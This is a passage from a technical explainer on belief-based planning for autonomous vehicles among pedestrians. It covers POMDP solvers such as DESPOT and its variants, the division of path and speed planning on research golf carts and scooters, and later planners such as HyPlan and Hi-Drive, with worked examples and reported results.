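Real observations are less conclusive. If the look were right only nine times in ten, a reading that the pedestrian is staying would lower the probability of crossing from 0.49 to just under 0.10, and passing would still have an expected penalty of about 97. The vehicle would stop whatever it saw, so the look would be worth nothing, and the value of slowing down would be −5 instead of −3.47. Three readings of staying in a row would lower the probability to about 0.13 per cent, low enough to pass. This pattern appeared in the phone-call run,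 where the golf cart kept slowing down even after the pedestrian's most likely intention had become to stand still.

### Solving every case in advance

In the example, the values of passing and slowing down are straight lines when plotted against $p$, and the best value at any belief is the higher of the two. Each line gives the value of a complete plan, such as "slow down, then pass or stop depending on what you see". The values at its two ends, (0, −1000) for passing and (−2, −5) for slowing down, form an alpha-vector. Finding a policy means finding the lines that are highest for at least one belief.

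In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues computed these lines before the vehicle set off. They divided the surroundings into 1-metre cells, used one-second time steps, and allowed the vehicle speeds of 0, 1 and 2 m/s. For each combination of vehicle state and pedestrian position, a solver called SARSOP produced a set of alpha-vectors over the possible destinations. While driving, the vehicle only had to look up the right set, find the line with the highest value at its current belief, and take the associated action.

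Hedging can mean speeding up, as it did in one simulated run at a zebra crossing. After five seconds, the pedestrian was about equally likely to walk on or to cross. A comparison planner that acted on the pedestrian's most likely destination kept its speed, and a second later it could neither stop nor pass in time. The precomputed policy accelerated while the pedestrian's intention was still uncertain, which put the vehicle ahead of the pedestrian before any conflict arose.

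Hedging helped most when the evidence of where pedestrians were going was eventually clear. In 4,500 simulated runs on a road with four possible destinations, when pedestrians walked without random deviation, the precomputed policy had an accident rate of 0.3 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for the rival. An accident here means coming within a set distance of a pedestrian. With the largest deviations, the rates were 5.0 and 5.8 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

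The method treats one pedestrian at a time. For several people, Bandyopadhyay's team ran a separate controller for each and carried out the most conservative of the chosen actions. This rule can fail in two ways. With the threshold of 0.2 per cent from the worked example, the vehicle would pass ten pedestrians who each have a 0.15 per cent probability of crossing, although the probability that at least one of them crosses is about 1.5 per cent, far above the threshold. The rule can also prevent the vehicle from accelerating clear of one pedestrian because the controller for another selects a lower speed.

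Computing a policy in advance for everyone together is infeasible. A plaza of 70 by 60 metres has 4,200 one-metre cells, so six people can occupy them in more than $5 \times 10^{21}$ ways, before counting the vehicle or anyone's intentions. A precomputed policy also assumes a fixed environment, so a newly parked car can make it obsolete. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2013) still ran a precomputed policy on a vehicle at a single campus crossing, where the problem is small.

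### Searching from the present belief

In online planning, the vehicle plans only from its current belief. It searches a tree of possible actions and observations, carries out one action, takes a new reading and searches again. Even with 3 actions, 100 possible observations and a depth of 4 steps, the last level of the tree has $3^4 \times 100^4$ nodes, or 8.1 billion. Bai and colleagues search to a depth of 90, and they count about $10^{31}$ possible observations when they round positions to half a metre and speeds to 0.03 m/s.

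They made the search manageable with an algorithm called DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree). *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) gives its full theory. The algorithm starts by sampling $K$ scenarios, typically 500. Each scenario contains a starting state drawn from the belief, in which every pedestrian has a definite destination, and a list of random numbers that determines all later chance events. Within a scenario, the same actions always lead to the same future. Every plan is tested on the same scenarios, so no plan looks better merely because its samples were more favorable.

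The sparse tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. In the case above, its last level has at most $3^4 \times 500 = 40{,}500$ nodes, 200,000 times fewer than in the full tree. Scenarios that have produced the same observations so far share a node, and the planner has to choose one action for all of them.

This last rule makes the planner hedge. An alternative called hindsight optimisation finds the best plan for each scenario separately and averages the results. In the worked example, it would pass immediately with no penalty in the scenarios where the pedestrian stays, and slow down and stop with a penalty of 5 in the others. The average of −2.45 overestimates the true value of −3.47 because each plan relies on knowing what the pedestrian will do. Ye and colleagues point out that hindsight optimisation maximises an upper bound on the value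 instead of the value itself.

### Bounds and the reactive controller

At a depth of 90, even the sparse tree could have more than $10^{45}$ nodes. DESPOT therefore builds only the parts that might change the decision, which it finds by keeping a lower and an upper bound on each node's value.

The planner gets its lower bound by simulating a default policy in each scenario. Bai and colleagues use a reactive controller that accelerates when the nearest pedestrian is beyond a far distance threshold, decelerates when someone is inside a near one, and otherwise maintains its speed. Simulating it takes little time, and since the vehicle could always drive this way, the best plan must be worth at least as much.

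The upper bound is deliberately optimistic. In a scenario without a collision, it is the reward for reaching the destination at top speed, as if the plaza were empty. In a scenario where the vehicle and a pedestrian collide, it is the collision penalty.

Each round of the search starts at the root and follows the action with the highest upper bound at each step down the tree. Among the observations that could follow an action, it takes the one whose node contributes most to the remaining uncertainty about the root's value. At the end of the branch, it adds new nodes, calculates their bounds and uses them to update the bounds back up to the root. Suppose that accelerating has bounds of −40 and −12, maintaining speed has −8 and −3, and decelerating has −7 and −5. The search explores maintaining speed next, and it never has to return to accelerating, because the upper bound for accelerating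 is below the lower bounds of both alternatives. The rounds continue until the gap between the root's bounds is small enough or the third of a second is up.

A reactive controller has obvious faults when it drives on its own. In the simulations by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, one that stopped whenever a pedestrian was within a set distance would wait for as long as someone stood at the kerb. Its crudeness matters less when it serves as the default policy, because the search can replace it wherever it finds a better plan. But the planner values everything beyond the explored part of the tree as if the reactive controller were driving there, so a plan whose benefit comes late can look worse than it is. When the search has little time, its decisions move closer to the reactive controller's.

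### Why the planner penalises complicated plans

A plan tuned to 500 scenarios may exploit accidents of the sample. If two of them happen to contain a pedestrian who steps aside at just the right moment, the search can find an ingenious manoeuvre that works in those two and nowhere else. Ye and colleagues counter this by regularisation. The planner maximises

$$\hat{V}_\pi(b_0) - \lambda\,|\pi|$$

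where $\hat{V}_\pi(b_0)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ over the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points in the policy, and $\lambda$ is a constant. A new decision point has to earn its place. If only 2 of the 500 scenarios reach a node and a special plan there would gain 20 points in each, the gain averaged over all scenarios is 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the planner leaves that node to the default policy. The same 20 points in 50 scenarios would average 2, which easily justifies the extra decision.

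When time runs out, the planner has a branching plan that covers many possible observations, but it sends only the first acceleration to the vehicle. It uses the later branches to estimate the value of that first action. A third of a second later, the planner gets a new reading and starts again.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sampling raises the question of how much a plan based on a few hundred futures can lose. Ye and colleagues answer it with a theorem. Shift the rewards so that they all lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Take any policy $\pi$, any constants $\tau$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a sparse tree of depth $D$ built from $K$ scenarios drawn at random from the belief $b_0$. With $|A|$ and $|Z|$ as the numbers of actions and observations, three abbreviations keep the formulas short:

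$$w = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}, \qquad M = \frac{R_{\max}}{(1+\alpha)(1-\gamma)}, \qquad G = \ln(KD|A||Z|)$$

Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy for which

$$w\,\hat{V}_{\pi'}(b_0) - \frac{M\,G\,|\pi'|}{\alpha K}$$

is largest among all policies $\pi'$ in the tree. Then, with probability at least $1-\tau$,

$$V_{\hat{\pi}}(b_0) \ge w\,V_{\pi}(b_0) - M\,(E_1 + E_2)$$

where the two error terms are

$$E_1 = \frac{G\,|\pi| + \ln(8/\tau)}{\alpha K}, \qquad E_2 = (1-\alpha)\left(\gamma^D + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\tau)}{K}}\right)$$

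The policy $\pi$ can be the best one that exists, so the theorem limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best. The possible shortfall shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, and it is smaller if a simple policy performs well. $G$ depends on the number of observations only through its logarithm, so $10^{31}$ observations add about 71 to it. This explains why a small sample can work in a crowd.

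The theorem guarantees little about the golf cart's absolute performance. With 500 scenarios, a depth of 90, three actions, $10^{31}$ observations, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side is below zero whenever $\pi$ has two or more decision points. Every policy satisfies such a bound, since the shifted rewards are never negative. For a comparison policy with ten decision points, the planner would need nearly 4,000 scenarios to raise the bound above zero. Ye and colleagues justify using 500 with their experiments, where that number worked well on some very large problems.

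The guarantee also assumes that the planner finds the best policy in the tree. If time runs out before it does, the possible loss increases by the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds at the root, as another theorem shows.

Both theorems compare values computed within the model, using its list of destinations, walking rule and penalties, so neither limits the probability of hitting someone. If the model assigns zero probability to a pedestrian turning back, its best policy will drive as though nobody ever does, and the theorems will still hold. Even with a perfect model, the best policy accepts some risk. In the worked example, it accepts the risk whenever the probability of crossing is below 0.2 per cent.

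### Dangers that the sample misses

A planner that samples future scenarios at random estimates the risk of rare events poorly. Suppose an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a collision. If the planner samples 500 scenarios, there is about a 61 per cent chance ($0.999^{500}$) that none contains a collision, in which case it estimates the risk as zero. If exactly one does, it estimates the risk as 0.2 per cent, twice the true figure. With a collision penalty of 1,000, the true expected penalty is 1, but the estimate is usually either 0 or 2, so the planner may switch between actions from one decision to the next.

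*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2019) presents IS-DESPOT, an algorithm that draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur. To correct for this, it weights each scenario by its true probability divided by the probability with which the planner drew it. In the example, the planner could draw the collision in 10 per cent of scenarios and give each of them a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. About 50 of the 500 scenarios would then contain a collision, each contributing 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the average over all 500 would be close to the correct value of 1. The chance of drawing no collisions would be negligible.

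The team proved that DESPOT's guarantee still holds for any reasonable choice of sampling distribution. Choosing a good one requires knowing where the danger lies, so the team also developed a way to learn this beforehand. Reweighting only makes the planner more likely to sample events that the pedestrian model already allows, so a behaviour with zero probability in the model never appears, whichever distribution the planner uses.

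A planner can also draw more scenarios if it has time to simulate them. *HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018) divides the work between a CPU and a graphics processor. Several CPU threads search the tree at once, and a temporary penalty on each branch already in use steers them to different branches. When a thread reaches the end of a branch, the graphics processor simulates all actions and scenarios there in parallel.

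Running DESPOT in parallel made the search about 300 times faster in two other robot tasks and 15.4 times faster in a simulated crowd with 20 pedestrians. Within a tenth of a second, ordinary DESPOT could handle only 100 scenarios, while the parallel version used 1,000. The collision rate fell from 0.00177 to 0.00061. The vehicle also covered less distance, 10.0 against 12.5, so part of the improvement came from driving less aggressively, as one would expect when a planner considers more of the dangerous possibilities. A version that used only the graphics processor had about the same collision rate but made less progress. The team also ran the algorithm on a vehicle on a campus plaza.

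### When every scenario ends up alone

DESPOT sorts scenarios by their observations, and in a crowd nearly every scenario soon produces a different one. This makes the speed-up smaller and also affects the quality of decisions. Suppose rounding gives each of six pedestrians two equally likely positions at every step. After one step there are 64 possible observations, so a node holds about eight of the 500 scenarios. After two steps there are 4,096 possible sequences of observations, and nearly nine in ten scenarios are alone in their nodes.

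A node with one scenario contains no uncertainty, so the planner picks the best action as if it knew the future. *DESPOT-α* (Garg, Hsu and Lee, 2019) explains that the planner then underestimates uncertainty and chooses over-optimistic actions. In the illustration, it would plan as if every pedestrian's intention became obvious within two-thirds of a second, although the evidence may take several seconds to build up.

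Garg and colleagues keep all the scenarios in every node and change only their weights. If a pedestrian takes a step that fits the restaurant better, a scenario in which they are heading for the bus stop stays in the node with a lower weight. This preserves the uncertainty but requires far more calculation. To reduce the calculation, the algorithm reuses alpha-vectors between nodes that differ only in their latest observation. In simulation, it outperformed DESPOT on problems with many observations, including a vehicle among many pedestrians.

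*Vec-QMDP* goes the other way and builds the simplification in. It uses an approximation called QMDP, in which all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The value of an action is

$$Q(b,a) \approx \bar{R}(a) + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k} V_k(s'_k)$$

where $\bar{R}(a)$ is the immediate reward averaged over the $K$ scenarios, $s'_k$ is the state that the action leads to in scenario $k$, and $V_k$ is the best value obtainable from there by a driver who knows that scenario. Once the first action is fixed, the scenarios have nothing to do with one another. The planner can therefore spread 64 of them over eight processor threads and simulate several at once within each thread.

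Vec-QMDP builds its tree 227 to 1,073 times faster than a planner that runs one simulation at a time, and about 155 times faster than HyP-DESPOT. It chooses an action in 9 to 14 milliseconds, or 65 milliseconds including the time to predict other road users' behavior.

Driving did not improve in proportion to planning speed. On a standard test of recorded city scenes with simulated traffic that reacts to the vehicle, Vec-QMDP scored 93.15 out of 100 in 9 milliseconds, and HyP-DESPOT scored 93.07 in 259. Scores levelled off at about 14 milliseconds, even when the planner had up to 100. The scenes are streets with lanes and reference paths, so it is unclear how much the faster planning would help on a plaza.

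### Why QMDP undervalues looking

If uncertainty will disappear anyway, the planner has no reason to accept a higher penalty to gain information. Suppose a parked van partly hides the pedestrian in the worked example. The vehicle can stay where it is for a penalty of 1 and learn nothing, or creep forward for a penalty of 2 and see the pedestrian clearly. It can then pass or stop, with the same penalties as before.

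If the vehicle creeps forward, it will then pass or stop correctly, with an expected penalty of 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 4 = 2.47, for a total of 4.47. If it stays put, the uncertainty remains and the best it can do is stop, for a total of 5, so creeping forward is better. QMDP assumes that the uncertainty is resolved after either action, so it assigns 3.47 to staying put and 4.47 to creeping forward, and the vehicle stays put. At the next decision nothing has changed and the calculation gives the same answer, so the vehicle can wait indefinitely without getting the information it needs.

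*Vec-QMDP* names this as its main limitation. It argues that the assumption suits driving because planners usually receive a fixed set of predicted trajectories and can still benefit from observations that arrive by themselves. That is reasonable when the view is clear and the pedestrian model ignores the vehicle, as on the Singapore plaza, because no action there reveals more than another. It is less reasonable when people are hidden behind obstacles or respond to the vehicle. Even with a clear view, timing is a problem, because each of Vec-QMDP's actions lasts two seconds and a pedestrian walking towards two neighbouring shop doors may take much longer than that to reveal which one they are heading for.

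Adding a reward for reducing uncertainty can partly correct this problem. With such a reward, Vec-QMDP scored 16.8 on a test in which a robot has to inspect rocks before collecting them, while DESPOT scored 13.4. Vec-QMDP took 4 milliseconds per decision and DESPOT took 661. The comparison somewhat favors Vec-QMDP, since Ye and colleagues had reported a score of 18.6 for DESPOT on the same test with one second per decision.

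### Learned guidance for the search

Training can also shorten the search. Without it, a planner searches from scratch for each crowd, although many situations resemble earlier ones. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner from the Singapore group, trains neural networks on the decisions of a belief-tree planner and then uses them to guide further searches. MAGIC, from 2021, learns macro-actions, each a short sequence of actions that the planner treats as a single choice. Looking eight steps ahead involves $3^8 = 6{,}561$ sequences with three single-step actions, but only nine with three macro-actions of four steps each. The shorter search helps only if the learned macro-actions include a good one for the situation.

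Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, use a network to decide when to stop searching. For each node, it estimates the value and a confidence $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. HyPlan takes the estimate as the upper bound $U$ and moves the lower bound towards it:

$$L = (1-\varphi)L_0 + \varphi U$$

$L_0$ is a simple hand-written lower bound. The gap between the bounds becomes $(1-\varphi)(U - L_0)$, so a confidence of $\varphi = 0.9$ shrinks it to a tenth of $U - L_0$. The search then treats the node as nearly settled and explores other nodes.

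The team tested HyPlan in a simulator on about 23,000 scenes of nine types, all based on the most critical situations in a German study of real accidents, so high crash rates are expected. IS-DESPOT is the planner with importance sampling, and LEADER adds a learned model that directs its sampling towards critical pedestrian behaviour. NavPPO drives with HyPlan's network but without search.

| Planner | Crash rate | Time to goal | Time per decision | Belief nodes searched |
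|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOT | 18.4% | 16.9 s | 251 ms | 543 |
| LEADER | 12.6% | 16.7 s | 267 ms | 568 |
| NavPPO | 14.6% | 12.7 s | 33 ms | none |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 20.0 s | 161 ms | 16 |

HyPlan reached a crash rate similar to LEADER's with a far smaller tree, which supports the idea that most of an ordinary search covers situations a network can already judge. It also took about three seconds longer than IS-DESPOT to reach the goal, which Pfaffmann and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. Some of the safety may come from that caution. HyPlan's two bounds are no longer true bounds, so DESPOT's guarantee does not carry over. The risk was evident when the team removed the step that corrects the network's confidence against past errors, because that version drove least safely, although it decided fastest.

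### Planning one trajectory without branches

The main alternative to searching a belief tree is predictive control. At each step, a predictive controller forecasts where people will go, finds the best single sequence of controls for the next few seconds, carries out the first control and repeats the process. Online belief-tree planning also replans constantly, but its plans prescribe different actions for different observations. Engineers call these plans closed-loop, and a fixed sequence of controls open-loop.

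In the worked example, a predictive controller must choose one sequence of actions to follow whether or not the pedestrian stays. Slowing down and then passing has an expected penalty of more than 490, slowing down and then stopping has a penalty of 5, and braking hard at once has a penalty of 4.5, so the controller brakes hard. The belief-tree planner slows down instead, for an expected penalty of 3.47, because its plan includes passing if the pedestrian turns out to stay. Without the option of braking hard, both would slow down first, and after the next reading the predictive controller would replan and make the same choice as the tree. Leaving out the branches therefore matters only when it changes the first action, and it then tends to make the vehicle too cautious.

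The advantage of branching depends on what the vehicle will learn. With the look that is right nine times in ten, slowing down has a true penalty of 5, so the predictive controller is right to brake and QMDP, which still estimates that penalty at 3.47, is wrong. Some predictive controllers optimise a shared first stretch followed by a separate continuation for each possible behaviour. This recovers much of the benefit of branching when there are few possibilities.

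Bai and colleagues acknowledge that belief-tree planning uses more computing time to make better decisions, and they do not present it as a replacement for other methods. Predictive controllers have a practical advantage because they can choose any acceleration and steering angle within the vehicle's limits, while a belief tree grows with every option. Allowing three steering angles with each of the three accelerations would raise the number of action sequences at a depth of four from 81 to 6,561 for every sampled scenario.

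## How path and speed planning are divided on a robot vehicle

Bai and colleagues avoided that growth on their golf cart by keeping steering out of the belief tree. A separate planner chose the path, and the belief-tree search chose only the speed. This is path-first planning, but both planners replanned several times a second from the newest sensor readings.

### One cycle on the 2015 golf cart

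Bai and colleagues converted a Yamaha golf cart so that a computer could control its throttle, brake and steering. The cart's main sensor was a lidar, a laser range-finder, which covered a half-circle out to 30 metres. It also had a cheap web camera, wheel encoders and an inertial measurement unit.

In each cycle, software estimated the cart's position by comparing the lidar readings, wheel rotation and inertial measurements with a map the team had built from earlier lidar data. It tracked many possible positions at once and dropped those that fitted the readings badly.

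The software next looked for people by grouping neighbouring lidar points into clusters, each a possible pedestrian, and checking the camera image for the pattern of edges that a human figure produces. It tracked each confirmed person from one reading to the next. The belief tracker used each person's latest step to update the probabilities of their possible destinations, and both planners used these probabilities.

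The path planner searched for the path that minimized an objective function, calculated a steering angle from the path's first segment, and passed the whole path to the speed planner. The speed planner searched its belief tree with DESPOT and sent one acceleration to the vehicle controller.

The controller turned these outputs into movements of the wheels and pedals. It steered by pure pursuit, a method that picks a point on the path a distance $d$ ahead and follows the circular arc through it. If that point lies at an angle $\alpha$ from the cart's heading and the axles are $L$ apart, the steering angle is

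$$\phi = \arctan\frac{2L\sin\alpha}{d}$$

A vehicle with axles 1.6 metres apart turns its front wheels about 10.5 degrees left to steer toward a point 3 metres ahead and 10 degrees to the left. The controller adjusted throttle and brake according to the current speed error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error was changing.

All of this ran in parallel on one computer with a four-core processor. The path planner produced about two paths a second and the speed planner made exactly three decisions, so some consecutive decisions used the same path. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the cart moved about 0.75 metres between paths. A separate rule triggered an emergency brake when anyone came within 0.5 metres.

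The speed planner rounds positions to half-metre squares, of which the plaza contains 16,800, and speeds to 50 values. With seven positions, for the cart and six people, this gives $16{,}800^7 \times 50$, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$, possible observations. The cart could travel 45 metres over the 90-step horizon, 15 metres beyond the lidar's range, so the far end of each simulated future could include ground where the cart could not yet have detected anyone.

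### How hybrid A* finds a path that a car can drive

A* is a standard search method that builds paths outwards from the start, always extending the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. On an ordinary grid, A* moves from cell centre to cell centre, which produces corners and sideways shifts that a car cannot follow.

Hybrid A* gives each state an exact position and heading, $(x, y, \theta)$. A move takes the vehicle a distance $\ell$ along its heading and then changes the heading:

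$$(x,\; y,\; \theta) \;\rightarrow\; (x + \ell\cos\theta,\;\; y + \ell\sin\theta,\;\; \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

On the golf cart, $\ell$ was 0.6 metres and $\Delta\theta$ could be any whole number of degrees from −18 to 18, which makes 37 possible moves. Turning 18 degrees every 0.6 metres follows a curve with a radius of about 1.9 metres, the tightest turn the planner could produce.

Tracking only exact positions would make the search infeasible, because ten moves can produce $37^{10}$ paths, or nearly five quadrillion. Hybrid A* therefore also records each state's grid cell. When two paths reach the same cell with nearly the same heading, it treats them as equivalent and keeps only the one with the lower cost.

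Suppose the cart starts at the origin, facing along the $x$ axis, and turns 5 degrees left after each of two moves. Its position is then (1.198, 0.052). A planner that rounded this to the nearest tenth of a metre would continue from (1.2, 0.1), nearly 5 centimetres to the side of where these moves take the cart. Hybrid A* rounds only for the comparison and continues from (1.198, 0.052). The path stays drivable, but it may not be optimal, because the search may have discarded a path that would have led to a better one.

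### What makes a path expensive

Bai and colleagues define the cost of a path $\rho$, made up of points $(x_0, y_0)$ to $(x_n, y_n)$, as

$$C(\rho) = \sum_{i=0}^{n}\lambda^i C_{\text{st}}(x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=0}^{n}\lambda^i C_{\text{ped}}(x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda^i C_{\text{sm}}(\rho, i)$$

The first sum covers fixed obstacles. The planner surrounds each one with a potential field, a cost that is highest at the obstacle and falls with distance, and stores the values in a grid of 10-centimetre cells. The second sum covers pedestrians. The third penalises curvature, scaled to a similar range of values so that the planner can weigh a swerve against a close pass. No term directly penalises path length. The search estimates the remaining cost as the driving distance to the goal with no obstacles, and this estimate draws the path towards the goal.

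The constant $\lambda$, at most 1, discounts costs further along the path. With an illustrative value of 0.95, a cost 3 metres ahead keeps 77 per cent of its weight and one 12 metres ahead keeps 36 per cent. The cart needs at least eight seconds to drive 12 metres and will have computed about 16 new paths by then, so a high-cost spot that far away may never matter.

The pedestrian cost depends on how much probability the belief tracker assigns to a single destination. Suppose someone has just left a shop and could be heading for any of several places. The planner puts a large potential field around the person's present position, so the path stays well clear of them on every side. If a few seconds of walking then raise the probability of the bus stop to 0.9, the planner replaces the large field with one along the first part of the route to the bus stop. This lowers the cost of the ground behind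 the person, so the path can pass there.

This treats uncertainty much more crudely than the speed planner does. Once the path planner switches to the most likely route, the remaining 10 per cent of the probability adds nothing to the cost of the other routes. In the previous section's worked example, a 0.2 per cent chance of crossing was enough to stop the vehicle from passing. The path planner can therefore choose a path past someone for whom the speed planner then has to brake.

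The pedestrian cost also leaves out time. A person walking at 1.2 m/s covers a 6-metre strip in five seconds and occupies only a small part of it at any moment. The planner penalizes the whole strip, so it may send the cart around ground that will be empty when the cart gets there. When the destination is uncertain, the field is placed at the person's present position, which a walking person leaves within a second or two. Replanning twice a second limits the effect of both errors.

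### The 2018 scooter

For their robot scooter, Luo and colleagues kept the same division, with hybrid A* for the path and a belief-tree search for the speed.

| | Golf cart, 2015 | Scooter, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Finding people | Lidar, checked with a web camera | Lidar mounted on top |
| Finding its own position | Same lidar, wheel encoders, inertial unit | Second lidar mounted low, wheel encoders, inertial unit |
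| Computer | Four-core processor | Laptop with an Intel i7 processor and a GeForce GTX 1050M graphics processor |
| Path planning | About 2 per second | 3 per second |
| Speed planning | 3 per second | 3 per second |
| Pedestrian model | Straight line to the destination | PORCA |

The scooter had a new path for every speed decision and moved at most 33 centimetres between path updates, less than half as far as the golf cart. It detected people using only lidar, grouping the laser points into clusters and matching the clusters between successive readings.

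The speed planner ran no faster than in 2015, even with the addition of a graphics processor, because PORCA requires a separate avoidance calculation for every pedestrian at each simulated step. HyP-DESPOT, the parallel search on the scooter, runs those calculations side by side. According to Cai and colleagues, a graphics processor typically takes 400 to 800 clock cycles to fetch data from its main memory, compared with about 15 for an ordinary processor, so it is worth using only for large batches of identical work such as these simulations.

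### Why the teams split the task

The golf cart planned its path and speed separately mainly to limit the number of actions, since DESPOT samples observations but keeps a branch for every action. Combining the 37 heading changes with the three accelerations would have given the search 111 actions. Over four steps, that makes about 152 million action sequences, compared with 81 for the accelerations alone.

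A fixed path also makes the default policy easy to write, because the reactive controller only has to follow that path. If the search could steer, it would reach positions all over the plaza, and the controller would need a sensible route to the goal from each one.

Bai and colleagues also give a practical reason for the division, which let them test the parts separately. To find out what the belief-tree search contributed, they replaced only the speed planner with a reactive controller and left the path planner and belief tracker unchanged. Luo and colleagues removed the choice of path in two of their three simulated scenarios by having the vehicle drive 16 metres in a straight line, so any difference in results came from the speed planners.

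### What the split gives up

The path planner compares paths without estimating how long the cart will take to drive them. Suppose one path is 20 metres long and passes someone who might step out, and another is 23 metres long and clear. If the planner rates the longer path slightly worse because of its extra bends, it chooses the shorter one. The speed planner then slows the cart for the pedestrian, which adds six seconds. At 1.5 m/s, the short path takes 19.3 seconds including the delay, and the clear one would have taken 15.3. The speed planner could have calculated the delay, but it receives only the chosen path, so all it can do is slow the cart down.

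Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg argue in *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) that the two-step process can make a vehicle stall when someone blocks its path, because the speed planner has to wait for the path planner to find a way round.

The speed planner also keeps the golf cart on its present path throughout each 30-second simulated future, although the path planner would replace that path about 60 times in that period. The search cannot account for the possibility that the cart could steer around somebody later, so the cart is likely to brake earlier than necessary.

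One way to plan steering and speed together is to add speed to hybrid A* and check for collisions with pedestrians' predicted positions. Luo and colleagues built such a planner for comparison. It assumed that everyone would keep their current velocity and could not plan for other possibilities, and it hit pedestrians in simulation.

The other way is joint planning in the belief tree, which is what Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2022. They solved the problem of the default policy by calculating routes from everywhere at once. In their fast marching method, a wave spreads from the vehicle's goal across a grid, at speed $F = 1$ in free cells and $F = 0$ in obstacles. The time $T(x)$ at which it reaches a position $x$ satisfies

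$$F(x)\,|\nabla T(x)| = 1$$

$T$ is lowest at the goal and has no other low point where a simulated vehicle could get stuck. From any cell, the default policy moves in the direction in which $T$ falls fastest, and a reactive controller sets the speed. All simulations can share one calculation of the wave until the fixed obstacles change. The team also tried a roadmap, a network of collision-free points and connections, which performed about as well. In their simulations, joint planning was considerably more efficient than the path-first method and no less safe.

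In one simulated run in *LeTS-Drive* (2019), which plans path and speed jointly, a group of pedestrians ahead and to the right was blocking the vehicle's way. The vehicle estimated that they were heading for a similar destination and would therefore stay in the way, so it steered around them on a longer but quicker route. Its search used the pedestrians' inferred destination to choose the steering, whereas the golf cart's search could only have adjusted the speed.

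### Later systems that kept the split

HyPlan, a 2025 planner that uses a network to end its search early, still divides path and speed planning as the golf cart did. Pfaffmann and colleagues plan the path with a weighted form of hybrid A* and use the belief tree only for acceleration. The main change to the path planner is that its costs now come from a neural network's predictions of where other road users will go. Adding those predictions made driving marginally safer and reduced the search effort, but each decision took slightly longer.

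Path planning no longer seems to be the bottleneck. HyPlan took 161 milliseconds per decision, of which the speed search took 150, mostly to evaluate its network. Everything else, including path planning, took about 11 milliseconds.

All the methods in HyPlan's tests used hybrid A* to plan the path, so the tests compare ways of choosing speed. Any weakness in planning the path before the speed would affect every method.

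### Hi-Drive and a different division of the work

*Hi-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also plans in levels, but divides the work by degree of detail. The upper level chooses a manoeuvre, and the lower level works out the exact trajectory, including both path and speed. Both levels account for uncertainty, whereas the golf cart's planner treated it carefully only when planning speed.

Hi-Drive is a planner for city streets whose hidden variables describe drivers. Each nearby vehicle has an unknown intention $m$ (follow its lane, change left or change right) and an unknown style. The style is the speed a driver wants to reach if they stay in lane, or how far ahead they aim if they change lane. Drivers who aim further ahead move across more gently. After each observation $o_t$, the planner updates the probability of each intention by Bayes' rule, as the golf cart did for destinations,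 but its likelihood $p(o_t \mid m)$ averages over many sampled styles. A car drifting slowly towards a lane marking can then count as evidence of a cautious lane change, even though it fits an abrupt one badly.

The upper level searches a belief tree with DESPOT. Its actions are the same three manoeuvres, and it simulates each one for two seconds, or four for a lane change. Planning nine seconds ahead therefore takes at most five decisions in a row, which gives at most 243 sequences of manoeuvres. Deciding again at every 0.2-second simulation step would give about $3 \times 10^{21}$. The tree branches only on what the vehicle observes at the end of each manoeuvre, so the plan cannot include a change of course partway through one.

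The lower level uses importance sampling to draw a new set of scenarios in which dangerous behaviour is common. It simulates the chosen manoeuvres in each scenario to generate one candidate trajectory. It then tests every candidate in all the scenarios and selects the trajectory whose results have the best weighted average.

In *BoT-Drive*, an earlier version of the same paper, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the planner on nuPlan, which replays recorded city driving in 15-second simulated scenes. In the 1,118 regular scenes, the planner scored 92.57 out of 100, against 92.11 for PDM, the winner of the 2023 nuPlan competition. In 272 difficult scenes, it scored 81.32 against PDM's 76.07. The collision rate fell from 2.15 to 0.81 per cent in the regular scenes but only from 4.78 to 4.41 per cent in the difficult ones, a difference of one scene.

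The remaining collisions matter most for driving among pedestrians. When Jin and colleagues excluded those they attributed to pedestrians who did not react to the vehicle, the rate dropped to zero in the regular set, which corresponds to excluding all nine collisions, and to 1.47 per cent in the difficult set, which corresponds to excluding eight of twelve. The simulated pedestrians keep walking whatever the vehicle does, so some of these collisions may be artefacts that a real person would have prevented by stopping. In others, the vehicle may have relied on someone to give way. The rates do not separate these two kinds of collision. Hi-Drive's intentions and styles are those of drivers in lanes, so they describe a person on foot poorly.

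A second test used 100 scenes of 40 seconds each, recorded by autonomous vehicles in Shanghai. The planner had no collisions and always reached its goal. A simple path-first planner, which found a path with A* and set the speed with a car-following formula, collided in 1.7 per cent of runs and took 42.7 seconds on average, compared with 41.4 for the first planner. Because the path-first planner also ignored uncertainty, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from planning path and speed separately.

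When the planner used only the most likely scenario, the collision rate rose to 2 per cent. Without the extra dangerous scenarios at the lower level, the rate was 1 per cent. With the horizon shortened from nine seconds to four, the vehicle had no collisions but missed its goal in 1.1 per cent of runs.

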